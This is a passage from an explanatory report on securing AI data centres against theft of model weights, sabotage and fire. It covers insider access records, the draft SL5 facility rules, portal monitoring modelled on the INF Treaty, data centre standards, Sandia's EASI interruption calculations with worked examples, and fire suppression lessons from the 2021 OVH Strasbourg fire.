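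| They collect a spare unit from the store | Asset tracking | Serial number of the spare, both signatures |
| They open rack 41 | Electronic rack lock and camera | Badge number, opening and closing times, video |
| They swap the units | Tamper-evident seals and a check of the new unit's identity | Old and new seal numbers, result of the check |
| They hand over the failed unit | Control of outgoing equipment and media | Receipt for return to the maker, or certificate of destruction |
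| They leave | Exit screening and anti-passback | Search result, two exit times |

Someone could fake or misread any one of these records, so they are most useful when compared. If the rack log shows that the pair also opened rack 43, or spent 90 minutes on a 20-minute job, a supervisor can ask why. Comparing the records at the end of the month may be early enough to recover stolen accelerators, but to stop a thief from leaving with copied weights, the system has to raise an alarm as soon as someone opens the wrong rack.

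### Insiders and unlogged access

A mechanical rack lock keeps no record of who opened the rack. The door log still shows who was in the hall, but on a busy day that may be dozens of people among hundreds of racks. Cameras can show who opened a rack if they cover every aisle and the operator keeps the video long enough. Nobody is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights at a rack, but this is only mildly reassuring because a copy made at an unlogged rack might leave no trace.

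Better evidence comes from a theft of government secrets. Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA, took secret material home over about 20 years before his arrest in 2016. Prosecutors estimated that the digital material came to about 50 terabytes, as much data as the weights of several frontier models. He held a top-secret clearance and worked in buildings with guards and badge checks. The case shows that a vetted insider can take a great deal of data out of a guarded building undetected, though it is little evidence of how often this happens.

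Vetting happens mostly at the start of a job, so it can miss later changes in a person's behaviour. NIST describes compelling evidence that workplace behaviour, such as persistent resentment or conflict with colleagues, often precedes some types of insider crime. Managers and human resources staff are therefore more likely to spot trouble early than someone reviewing door logs. But many unhappy employees never steal anything, and closer monitoring may make them unhappier. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, including California and Illinois.

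### The draft SL5 rules

The SL5 draft is the most detailed public attempt to set such rules for AI. Its facility rules adapt ICD 705, the US government's directive on rooms that hold classified intelligence. The draft is version 0.1, from March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues updated the web copy on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number, and the facility rules on its *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* page, by the SL5 Task Force, match the March text.

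A Red Zone is a hardened enclosure containing every system with network access to protected information, including office computers that researchers use to reach it. A Black Zone may be in the same building but has no network path to that information. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, and pipes and ducts must not leave gaps in it. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Every entry and exit has a vestibule.

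Only people in the top of five vetting tiers may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including staff one tier down and vendors' technicians, needs a top-tier escort throughout. Two authorised people must be present at all times, so on a strict reading a repair by a vendor's technician would occupy three people, including the technician. Staff in every tier fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances. The top two tiers also require interviews with the applicant and referees. People in the top tier face restrictions on later jobs and are rechecked every 13 months, compared with every 18 months in the lowest tier.

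Private companies cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private vetting is enough for SL5. Martin's case suggests that government vetting would not be enough on its own either.

Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in open storage, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. The draft does not specify which limit applies to a data hall. Running servers seem closer to open storage, because the weights are in use and a rack does not protect them as a safe would. To meet the 5-minute limit on a large campus, the operator would need to station guards near each Red Zone.

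An operator does not need to adopt every rule in ICD 705. The rules it needs depend on whether it fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, AI systems acting on their own and the theft of research ideas. Soundproof walls protect conversations about research but do little to protect a file of weights, so an operator worried only about weight theft might be able to omit them. An operator that fears sabotage would probably have to extend strict access rules to power and cooling rooms that contain no secrets. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet published the subset of rules for each set of threats, or settled how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that Red Zones share.

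Certification is also weak, because the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the facility. The group itself asks whether this gives meaningful assurance. An official alternative is not close. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers the computing environment but leaves the site, building and staff to a separate initiative. Nevo proposes starting with small government-backed pilot sites that run models but do not train them.

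### Repairs in a large cluster

Strict entry rules slow repairs, which large clusters need often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Hardware faults caused most of them. If every fault required a technician to request a badge, wait for a partner and pass through the vestibule while thousands of accelerators sat idle, the delays could cost more than many developers would accept.

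But a training run rarely has to wait for a technician. Meta's software handled almost all of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. NVIDIA's *Which GPU systems detect a failing accelerator and resume the job* (2026) describes similar software, which isolates a failing accelerator and restarts the job without waking an engineer. NVIDIA is selling this software, but Meta's figures support the claim that most jobs can resume without staff. With enough spare accelerators running, technicians can replace the failed ones in a planned daily visit.

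The extra labour also looks affordable. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 interruptions a day. If half of them each needed two people for an hour, that would be 47 hours of work a day, or about six full shifts. It may be harder to find enough technicians who can pass the top tier of vetting and are willing to live with its restrictions.

The objection is stronger against sealed enclosures. Petrie and Aarne point out that an enclosure with more accelerators is more likely to need maintenance, and never reopening it is better for security. If one accelerator in 20 failed each year, about 97 percent of 72-GPU racks would have at least one failure a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing more accelerators than the job needs and leaving the failed ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's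 grid of linked chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

Developers could also apply the strictest rules to fewer racks. The SL5 draft leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A smaller enclave means fewer difficult repairs. But training a frontier model puts its weights on thousands of accelerators at once, so a small enclave helps more with running finished models than with training new ones.

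### Portal monitoring

Arms control inspectors have used exit screening on a much larger scale. In portal monitoring, inspectors watch everything that leaves a site without searching the site itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. Inspectors could watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant.

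Inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, a legal missile with a similar first stage that the plant still made. The second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Inspectors weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and the treaty allowed them to scan its contents. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile at random and have its canister opened.

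Even under the INF Treaty, inspectors depended on their hosts' cooperation. On 1 March 1990 the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan a railcar with a new X-ray system, which the Soviets did not yet accept as ready for use. The railcar stayed in the American compound until 9 March, when the Soviets took it away. Two more left that day without a scan, although inspectors examined them by hand. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and scanning began by the end of the month, according to FAS. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*.

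Scher and Thiergart propose portal monitoring for AI data centres, so that countries could check that declared chips stay where they are. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, and that the system could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors would also install cameras inside to detect anyone removing, swapping or modifying chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections as possible now but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Portal monitoring is continuous, but it needs inspectors or trusted cameras at every exit all year.

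*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that data centres with more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, are hard to hide, but that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. It also recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computers, which would leave inspectors with fewer harmless deliveries to check. A country might still hide chips in a secret room at a declared site, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors watch the exits of both the building and any rooms they have not yet searched during an inspection.

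Soviet inspectors at Magna could ignore vehicles below a certain size because missiles are large, but a car boot can hold several AI accelerators. Inspectors at a data centre would have to search cars and bags as well as trucks, and even then they would be unlikely to find a memory card. Scher and Thiergart accept that it may be easy to verify that a site can prevent chip theft, but harder to verify the much stronger security that model weights need.

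Monitoring could also weaken that security, since a foreign inspector might be a spy. The SL5 draft bans conferencing cameras and microphones from Red Zones, and a foreign government's camera in the data hall would be harder to accept. A developer would have less to fear from inspectors who stay at the exits, as at Votkinsk, and never enter the hall.

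## Where external ends and internal begins, and what each adds

Many measures at a data centre are hard to label external or internal. The same was true of the American inspectors at Votkinsk, who stood outside the missile plant but looked for things coming out. The label matters because it often determines who pays for a measure and who checks that it works.

### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest line follows place and runs along the building shell, which anyone can find on a floor plan.

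If the line is based on access, external controls stop outsiders and internal controls restrict people with a valid pass, wherever the measures are. If it is based on the direction of what is being stopped, external controls keep threats from coming in, and internal controls keep things from spreading or leaving, such as a fire or a copy of the model weights.

All three methods make a perimeter fence external and a rack lock internal. They disagree about many of the measures in between.

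| Measure | By place | By who already has access | By what it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked cage around an outdoor chiller | External | Internal: most people in the yard have passes | Internal: limits movement around the site |
| Lock on the hatch between roof and top floor | External | Both: climbers have no pass, technicians do | External on the way down, internal on the way up |
| Inner door of the loading dock | Internal | External: drivers have no access beyond the dock | External: keeps out tampered goods |
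| Door of a rented hall | Internal | External: other customers' staff have no access | External: keeps strangers out of the hall |
| Reader that refuses a contractor's badge at the data hall | Internal | Internal: the contractor has a valid badge | Internal: limits movement in the building |
| Search of cars leaving the gate | External | Internal: the drivers have passes | Internal: keeps chips and drives from leaving |

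In the European EN 50600 standards for data centres, the protection required for outdoor equipment such as chillers and transformers depends little on the building shell. CENELEC's *EN 50600-2-5* (2021) gives every space a Protection Class from 1 (public areas) to 4 (areas open only to named staff who need to be there). A draft part on cooling, *prEN 50600-2-3:2026* (2026), requires Class 3 or above for all cooling equipment, indoors or out. If pipes cross an area of a lower class, the operator must monitor them for unauthorised access.

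The matching draft on power, *prEN 50600-2-2:2026* (2026), applies the same rule to supply equipment only where the owner of the premises controls that equipment. A transformer on the data centre's land may belong to a utility or another company, so two identical transformers in the same yard could fall under different rules.

Drivers and goods need separate treatment at the loading dock. The driver is an outsider who is allowed into one room, whereas a delivered server will go all the way to a rack. The inner door is therefore effectively the edge of the site for goods, and the inspection there may be the only thing that stops a tampered server.

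For a tenant renting a hall, outsiders include people the landlord has already let into the building. Another customer's technician can legitimately pass the gate and lobby, and may walk past the tenant's door every day. NPSA tells customers that meet-me rooms are also part of their perimeter, even though they are deep inside the building.

A contractor with a valid badge can be an insider in one part of a site and an outsider in another. The international standard on data centre security systems (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines an authorised person as someone who has passed an assessment and then received credentials for specific areas. A chiller mechanic, for example, may be authorised in the yard but not in the data hall. When the contract ends, the mechanic becomes an outsider everywhere, but only if someone cancels the badge.

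Location is the most practical basis for labelling controls as external or internal, because two people with the same floor plan will usually agree on the label. But it is a poor guide to how useful a control is, which depends on who the attacker is and where they are heading.

### How the standards divide the matter

CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, and ISO/IEC divide physical security into the same five parts:

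- unauthorised access
- intrusion
- fires that start in data centre spaces
- other harmful events in those spaces, such as leaks
- harmful events outside them, such as floods and explosions

The distinction between internal and external matters mainly for fire and other environmental events. The boundary is the edge of the data centre's own spaces rather than the building shell. For example, if a data centre occupies two floors of an office block, a fire in a law firm upstairs is an external event.

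To control people's access, the standards use nested areas. CENELEC's model has four layers, and areas of a high class can be separate "islands" surrounded by areas of a lower class. The corridors and cable routes between islands then need separate attention. Roofs, car parks and racks all come under the same heading, access to the premises.

A draft revision of the series' general part, *prEN 50600-1:2026* (2026), clarifies that a whole data centre has no single Protection Class. An operator who advertises a "Class 4 data centre" probably means the separate Availability Classes, which grade the redundancy of power, cooling and cabling.

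The current European and international editions also cover intrusion in a separate chapter from unauthorised access. Access rules determine who may open a door, and intrusion rules deal with someone who breaks it down. ISO/IEC distinguishes forcible threats from surreptitious attacks, in which the attacker tries to remain undetected.

The draft general part says that a barrier's delay should exceed the time needed to stop the intruder, and that the delays of several barriers add up. A site that detects intruders too late could still meet this requirement if it is read literally. For example, if guards need 300 seconds to stop an intruder, barriers that take 400 seconds to get through would meet it, even if the first alarm sounds when the intruder has only 250 seconds of work left.

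NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, instead sorts the controls in its physical and environmental (PE) family by function. PE-3 covers a facility's entrances and exits, and an optional addition covers the rooms that contain the computers. PE-23 covers where to put the facility, and PE-18 covers where to put equipment inside it. This distinction is about as close as the family comes to separating external from internal controls.

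The catalogue also leaves many locations for the user to specify. Its control on access vestibules doesn't fix where they go, so one organisation might put them at the front door and another at the data hall. Thiergart and colleagues specify every entrance and exit of a Red Zone. They treat fences, building entrances and the controlled areas around a Red Zone as layers that raise the chance of detecting intruders before they reach the zone.

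### Who answers for what in rented space

According to NPSA, in most data centres the operator is responsible for the perimeter, the site and the building, and the customer controls access to its own racks. Large AI developers often rent computing capacity from a cloud company, which may rent the hall from a landlord. In that case, the developer has no contract with whoever employs the guards.

Liquid cooling puts another boundary inside the hall. Under the draft cooling standard, if one pumping unit supplies coolant to several racks, the building's responsibility ends at each rack's inlet. If the unit serves a single rack, it counts as part of the computing equipment. A tenant could therefore be responsible for a pump in one hall but not for a similar pump in the next.

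The operator usually controls the building management system, which runs ventilation and cooling. NPSA suggests that customers ask whether their equipment connects to it, who can use it, and whether anyone has tested it for software weaknesses. Staff should run it from a secure area rather than the reception desk. A tenant with good rack locks could still lose a training run if someone turned off the cooling from an unattended computer.

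NPSA suggests that tenants ask the operator to put all their racks together, which makes access easier to control and leaves fewer cables crossing the hall. It also suggests discussing whether tenants can install their own detection at the rack, room or hall. A tenant that does so has to arrange for its alarms to reach the landlord's guards. If a rack alarm goes to the tenant's security office in another city, and someone there has to look up the landlord's telephone number, the guards will respond later.

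Certificates cover only part of this. *EN 50600*, from the German certifier TÜV NORD, lists nine areas of assessment, including construction, fire protection, power and security systems. A tenant can learn a good deal about the landlord from such an audit, but it cannot show whether the tenant keeps its own access lists up to date.

SOC 2 reports, which American cloud companies commonly give their customers, list controls that the auditor assumes the customer operates. They can also leave out the cloud company's suppliers, which auditors call the carve-out method. A developer could therefore receive a clean report on its cloud provider that covers neither the developer's access lists nor the fence around a data centre the provider rents.

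IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a US think tank report that drew on 21 experts, counts weaknesses that several vendors and providers share responsibility for among the most urgent to fix. It says no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. The SL5 draft has since begun to fill that gap, but it is voluntary. In the meantime, a tenant can learn more by testing the landlord's response than by reading the contract. With the landlord's consent, it could open one of its own racks without a repair ticket and time how long someone takes to arrive.

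### Adversary path analysis

Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), a method from the nuclear industry, uses that response time to estimate what each control adds. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs and tests security for US nuclear sites, developed it in the 1970s. Bennett described it in *EASI* (1977) as simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* later included it as an appendix, *EASI Model*.

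The analyst picks a target and a path to it, such as over the fence, across the yard, through a door and down a corridor, then divides the path into tasks and estimates how long each takes. The analyst also marks each sensor's location, estimates its chance of detecting the attacker, and adds the guards' response time. EASI then calculates the probability of interruption, which is the chance that the guards learn of the attack in time to reach the attacker.

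Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the mathematics. The chance of an alarm at a sensor is the chance that it detects the attacker, multiplied by the chance that the message reaches the guards. The chance that they then arrive in time depends on μ, the average time the attacker still needs minus the average response time, and on σ, the standard deviation of that difference:

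P(in time) ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

If the two averages are equal, the guards have a 0.5 chance of arriving in time. If the guards are ahead by one standard deviation, the chance is about 0.85. Each sensor then adds the chance that every earlier alarm failed, multiplied by the chance that its own alarm works and the guards arrive in time.

In Bennett and Sasser's example, a saboteur climbs a fence and crosses open ground watched by a camera that has a 0.3 chance of detecting anyone. The component the saboteur wants to destroy is behind two locked doors, each with an alarm that has a 0.97 chance of detecting an intruder. The guards need 4 minutes to respond, and messages reach them nine times in ten. If the camera detects the saboteur, 7.6 minutes remain before the saboteur can finish. The outer door alarm leaves 3.6 minutes, and the inner door alarm leaves 6 seconds.

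The probability of interruption is only 0.35 because both door alarms, though excellent, usually sound too late. Raising the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the probability of interruption to 0.75. Keeping the poor camera but cutting the response time to 2 minutes increases it to 0.91, because the outer door alarm then sounds in time.

A simplified version drops the standard deviations and message failures. It counts a sensor only if the remaining delay exceeds the response time, and treats sensors as independent:

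P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here each p is the detection chance of one timely sensor. The product is the chance that all of them miss.

### A worked example

Suppose guards need 300 seconds to reach a rack, which is the SL5 draft's limit for material in open storage. The other figures are invented.

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Remaining delay | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
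| Fence | 0.6 | 400 seconds | Yes |
| Building door | 0.8 | 370 seconds | Yes |
| Vestibule | 0.9 | 250 seconds | No |
| Rack | 0.5 | 120 seconds | No |

An outsider who wants to wreck the rack has to get past all four layers. Only the fence and the building door can detect the intruder early enough for responders to arrive in time. Their probabilities of missing the intruder are 0.4 and 0.2, so the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.92. The vestibule has the best sensor on the path but doesn't raise this probability, because its alarm sounds 50 seconds too late.

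Now suppose staff wedge the vestibule open and leave the racks unlocked, which removes 150 seconds of delay inside the building. The remaining delay falls to 250 seconds at the fence and 220 at the door. Neither sensor has changed, but the probability of interruption is now 0. The external sensors were useful only because internal barriers delayed the intruder after the alarm.

A technician assigned to repair that rack sets off no alarms on the way in. Only the rack's alarm might sound, with 120 seconds left, so the probability is again 0. Exit screening can raise the probability for theft, because a thief also has to get out. If the walk out and the search add 240 seconds, 360 seconds remain at the rack, and the rack sensor gives a probability of 0.5. A saboteur finishes before reaching the exit, so the probability for sabotage stays at 0.

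These results change abruptly when a delay crosses 300 seconds, whereas results with real guards and burglars would change gradually. Sandia's full formula smooths out the jump. The last column below assumes that every time has a standard deviation of 30 percent, that every message gets through, and that the missing 150 seconds come evenly from the tasks inside the building.

| Attacker | Simplified result | Full formula |
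|---|---|---|
| Outsider, all delays in place | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Outsider, 150 seconds of interior delay removed | 0 | 0.25 |
| Insider at the rack, sabotage | 0 | 0.02 |
| Insider at the rack, theft with exit screening | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The order is the same, but the highest and lowest values are less extreme. An operator who relied on the simplified 0.92 would be overconfident, because the guards are only 70 to 100 seconds ahead and will sometimes be slow.

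*Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise set at an imaginary nuclear site, shows the same difference between theft and sabotage. On the weakest path for theft, the thief still needs 260 seconds to get away at the last point where detection is useful, and the guards need 146 seconds to respond. The escape takes up 140 of the thief's 260 seconds. A saboteur who needed as long at the target but did not have to escape would leave the guards only 120 seconds, 26 fewer than they need.

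### Perimeter first or interior first

People arguing about spending often claim either that a perimeter is useless against insiders, so the money should go on the interior, or that a strong perimeter keeps attackers out, so the interior needs little.

The case against the perimeter starts from the fact that insiders have permission to enter, at least in the areas their passes cover. The fence and door alarms will therefore probably not go off, though a bag search at the gate might still find a tool or an explosive.

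The perimeter still helps against many thieves, because they have to leave. Some or all of the 240 seconds in the example could come from a search at the site gate. Exit screening also depends on there being no other way out. An employee can avoid the search by dropping a drive from an unalarmed window or passing it through a fence to a friend. An insider who needs an accomplice with heavy tools also has to get that person past the fence. However, the perimeter adds nothing against a saboteur whose work is at the rack.

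Against that saboteur, shortening the response time may help most. If the two-person rule puts a second technician at the same rack, able to step in within 10 seconds, then 120 seconds is enough time. With the rack sensor's 0.5 chance of detection, the simplified probability rises from 0 to 0.5. It could be higher if the partner notices what the sensor misses, or much lower if the partner is distracted.

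The case for relying on the perimeter assumes that every attacker crosses it, that it detects nearly all of them, and that guards then arrive in time. Insiders cross it with permission, so the second assumption fails for them. It may hold for outsiders, though achieving that is expensive. Whether guards arrive in time depends on where the delay is. In the example, without the 150 seconds of interior delay, the probability that they do would be 0 even with perfect sensors at the fence and the door.

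The operator could instead add the missing delay outdoors, for example by building a second fence, inside the first, that takes 150 seconds to get through. The alarm on the outer fence would then leave 400 seconds again, and the probability would return to 0.6, or to 0.95 with a 0.95 sensor. Against outsiders, outdoor delay can therefore replace indoor delay as long as it comes after an alarm. It would probably cost more, because the second fence would run for kilometres around a large campus, while a few strong doors could provide the same delay inside.

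Outdoor equipment relies more on external controls, because interior doors do not delay an attacker who wants to damage a chiller. If the chiller is a minute's run from the fence and takes a minute to wreck, guards have two minutes after a fence alarm to stop the attacker. The operator then needs more delay around the chiller, an alarm further out, or guards much closer.

*Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI* (Chamberlin, 2025) argues for more attention to the interior, because operators may assume that interior zones are safe once people have passed the front door and leave them unmonitored. Chamberlin recommends locks, seals and access logs for every cabinet. This is reasonable protection against insiders, but the article gives no evidence of how often such attacks happen. It also reports that human error causes roughly 40 percent of outages, which is a reason to let fewer people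 touch the equipment, whether or not any of them are hostile. Chamberlin lists rooftop units, cable pathways and loading bays among the places that assessments tend to miss, and some of those are external.

The better investment depends on what the site already has. In the worked example, raising the fence sensor's detection probability from 0.6 to 0.9 improves the outsider result from 0.92 to 0.98. Adding 60 seconds of delay after the vestibule instead raises it to 0.992, because guards can then respond to the vestibule's alarm in time. Stationing guards a minute closer has the same effect and also helps against attackers on other paths.

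The order in which security upgrades are bought or presented affects how valuable each one looks. In *Path Analysis*, the saboteur's path starts with a probability of interruption of 0.54. Cutting the response time from 146 to 90 seconds raises it to 0.88, and two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence after that leaves it at 0.99. But if the operator had bought the sensor first and it detected four in five climbers, it would have raised the probability from 0.54 to nearly 0.7.

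### Limits of the model

The inputs are often guesses, and changing them can change the result substantially. If the fence and door sensors in the example have detection chances of 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.8, the result falls from 0.92 to 0.65. Bennett and Sasser make the user responsible for ensuring that the inputs match the real site, and call this a penalty of a simple method. Nuclear sites can draw on decades of tests in which people attack doors and walls with tools, but nobody seems to have published comparable tests of vestibules and rack locks in AI data centres.

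Adding up task times is also crude. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, at Sandia, criticise the traditional method for taking little account of uncertainty, complexity or the efficiency that attackers lose over a series of tasks. An attacker who has just cut through two doors may be slower at the third, so the model may underestimate the defence in that respect.

The assumption that sensors are independent is more likely to make the defence look stronger than it is. A storm can blind the cameras and shake the fence at once, and guards who have had 20 nuisance alarms that night may ignore the next one wherever it comes from. Alarms and door controls also run on computers. A hacker who silences the alarm server reduces every detection chance on the path to zero, but the formula would still give 0.92 if the analyst didn't know about the attack. Gordon and Wyss (2005) looked for ways to include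 this dependence on computers in calculations of interruption.

EASI examines one path at a time, but attackers can look for the weakest path. On the theft path in *Path Analysis*, the thief cuts through the vault wall instead of using the door. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* is a training tool that compares the paths in a diagram and finds those with the lowest probability of interruption. It compares only the paths the analyst has drawn, so if the analyst omits a route through the roof, the results will not cover it.

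The idea of a race does not fit stealthy intruders well. NPSA puts little weight on delay against espionage because an undetected spy, unlike a burglar who has set off an alarm, does not have to hurry. In the model, such a spy has a low chance of detection at every sensor, and those chances are the hardest to estimate because undetected spies do not appear in the records.

An attacker who uses deceit can avoid delay as well as detection. Bennett and Sasser mention a saboteur with false credentials, and would model this as the probability that the entrance detects the forgery. But a working badge takes only seconds to open a door that would take minutes to break down. The analyst therefore needs a separate path, with shorter delay times, for an attacker with a stolen badge. In *Path Analysis*, a thief with a stolen badge and PIN would face a 0.84 chance of detection through the staff entrance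 and 0.8 at the vehicle doors, so the thief would do better to break in there.

Guards may interrupt attackers without stopping them. EASI assumes that the guards who arrive can at least delay the attackers until reinforcements come. Sandia multiplies the probability of interruption by a separate probability of neutralisation to get the effectiveness of the whole system. If unarmed guards could stop a particular armed gang one time in four, the 0.92 probability of interruption in the example would give a system effectiveness of 0.23.

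The result is also conditional on an attack, so turning it into an expected loss would require the probability of one. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, argues that calculating expected loss this way is possible but probably not useful for managing risk. An operator can use EASI to choose between a better fence sensor and a stronger door, but needs other grounds for deciding how much to spend on either.

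## Controls against fire

Most data centre fires start inside the building, at a battery, cable or power supply, so fire protection relies mainly on internal controls, which aim to keep heat, smoke and water from spreading beyond one room. A fire wall works like an intruder barrier in Sandia's model, because it helps only if it holds until someone can deal with the threat. External controls, such as clearing brush around the walls and keeping fuel tanks away from them, play a smaller part.

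*Physical and Environmental Security Controls*, a 2007 guideline for state agencies from the Missouri Office of Administration, warns that smoke, corrosive gases and humidity from a fire anywhere in a building can damage computer systems throughout it.

### From the first smoke to the fire engines

Air sampling usually gives the earliest warning. A fan draws air from the room through pipes with small holes, and a detector shines light through the air to find smoke too thin to see. An ordinary detector works only once smoke drifts into it, which can take a long time in a hall where fans keep diluting the smoke. In the 2021 fire at the Strasbourg site of OVH, a French cloud company, air-sampling detectors found smoke on every floor within 15 minutes. The first optical detectors on the second floor took about an hour, according to BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre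 de stockage de données* (2022), the official French accident report.

The next step is to cut the power. Electricity can keep reheating whatever caught fire, and firefighters cannot safely spray much water on live equipment. Engineers design data centres to stay on, so if staff cut the grid supply, batteries power the equipment until the generators take over. Each room therefore needs a switch that disconnects all three sources, and staff need to know who may use it.

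People hesitate to use the emergency power-off switch because it stops every service in the room. The decision should be easier in a training hall, because training can resume from the last checkpoint. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $2 per GPU-hour and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden power cut wastes at most $100,000 of computing, far less than the cost of a single rack, plus the time needed to restart.

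Fire-rated compartments slow the spread of fire, which gives staff and firefighters time to respond. Laboratories rate a wall or floor by how long it resists fire in a test furnace, typically 60 or 120 minutes. The rating applies only if the doors are shut, dampers have closed the air ducts, and the gaps around cables are sealed. AI halls have many cables, and each new bundle through a wall leaves another gap to seal. The continuous walls that the SL5 draft requires around a Red Zone could also hold back smoke, but they would need a separate fire rating.

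Gas suppression systems fill a closed room with gas to put out a fire. Inert gases such as nitrogen and argon lower the oxygen level until the flames go out, while halocarbon gases mainly absorb heat. Neither type wets the equipment, so both suit fires in cables and circuit boards. But most systems can discharge only once, and the gas escapes through any open door. The noise of the discharge can also damage hard drives. In 2016, a test of such a system at an ING Bank data centre in Bucharest damaged so many drives that customers could not use their cards for about ten hours.

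Sprinklers can run for much longer. The pipes of an ordinary wet-pipe system are always full, so a knocked sprinkler head can soak the computers when there is no fire. The Missouri guideline bans these systems from computer rooms. A pre-action system keeps its pipes empty until a detector raises the alarm and a valve lets the water in. Each sprinkler still opens only when heat breaks its glass bulb, commonly at about 68°C, so usually only those nearest the fire release water. However, a failed detector or valve can leave the pipes dry during a fire.

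Firefighters may need to finish putting out the fire. They need a water supply, proof that the power is off, and someone who can open the doors and tell them where the batteries are.

### Batteries, power and coolant in AI halls

Operators increasingly use lithium-ion batteries for backup power because they take up less space and last longer than lead-acid ones. Their main danger is thermal runaway, which The Korea Times (2025) describes as an uncontrollable rise in temperature when a battery generates heat faster than the heat can escape. The hot cell gives off flammable gas and heats neighbouring cells until they fail too.

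Gas suppression can put out the flames around a battery cell but does little to stop the reactions inside it, some of which release oxygen. Cells can also reignite hours or days after the fire seems to be out. After the 2025 fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon, crews kept the burnt batteries in a water tank for two to three days, Asia Economy reported.

Water works against lithium-ion battery fires mostly by cooling the cells. It reacts less violently with them than with lithium metal, because they normally contain very little of the metal. BEA-RI recommends large amounts of water for thermal runaway, and considers powder and inert gas useful for fires outside the batteries.

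| Agent | Burning cables or circuit boards | Lithium-ion cells in thermal runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Inert or halocarbon gas | Effective if the room is closed and the power is off | May put out flames, but barely cools the cells |
| Dry powder | Effective, but leaves residue on equipment | May put out flames, but barely cools the cells |
| Water mist | Effective, with less water damage than sprinklers | Cools somewhat, if the droplets reach the cells |
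| Sprinklers or hoses | Effective, but wet the equipment | Best option in place, if enough water reaches the cells |
| Immersion in a tank | Not practical | Prevents most re-ignition after crews remove the batteries |

Data centres usually limit battery fires by putting the batteries in their own fire-rated room. That is impossible if the batteries are in the racks, as in some designs for large cloud companies. Google said in 2025 that it had installed more than 100 million lithium-ion cells in its data centres. Each rack needs only a small battery, since running a 120-kilowatt rack for four minutes takes 8 kilowatt-hours, a fraction of what an electric car stores. But the battery sits within centimetres of equipment worth millions, and the metal around it can block water from a ceiling sprinkler. Buyers can ask for results from UL 9540A, an American test in which a laboratory forces a cell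 into thermal runaway to see whether the fire spreads.

Higher power density adds other risks. A 120-kilowatt rack supplied at about 50 volts draws 2,400 amps, so a loose connection can get hot very quickly. The usual coolant, water mixed with glycol, does not burn easily, although a leak can cause a short circuit. Some operators instead submerge servers in oils that are hard to ignite but can burn. Liquid-cooled halls also need less airflow. The weaker airflow dilutes smoke less but may carry it to the sampling pipes more slowly, so operators may need sampling points inside the racks.

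The cost of the equipment is a reason to build smaller compartments. If a rack costs $3 million, a room of 100 racks puts $300 million at risk from one fire. Splitting the room into two equal compartments cuts that amount in half, but the operator has to pay for another wall and seal the openings where cables pass through it.

### Strasbourg, 2021

OVH's fire began almost simultaneously in two ground-floor rooms of its SBG2 building. One held batteries and the other held the inverter that converted their direct current to alternating current for the servers. Technicians had worked on the inverter the previous morning, and a sensor beside it recorded rising humidity before the inverter failed, but BEA-RI could not establish the cause of the fire. The batteries were lead-acid, so data centres that avoid lithium batteries still need fire walls.

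| Time on 10 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrive and find smoke and electric arcs |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts backup power to SBG2 |
| 01:28 | Fire has spread across the first floor |
| 01:50 | The electricity company cuts the grid supply from a substation |
| 02:00 | The whole building is on fire |
| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe enough for large amounts of water |
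| 02:57 | A fireboat arrives on the canal |
| 10:02 | The fire is out |

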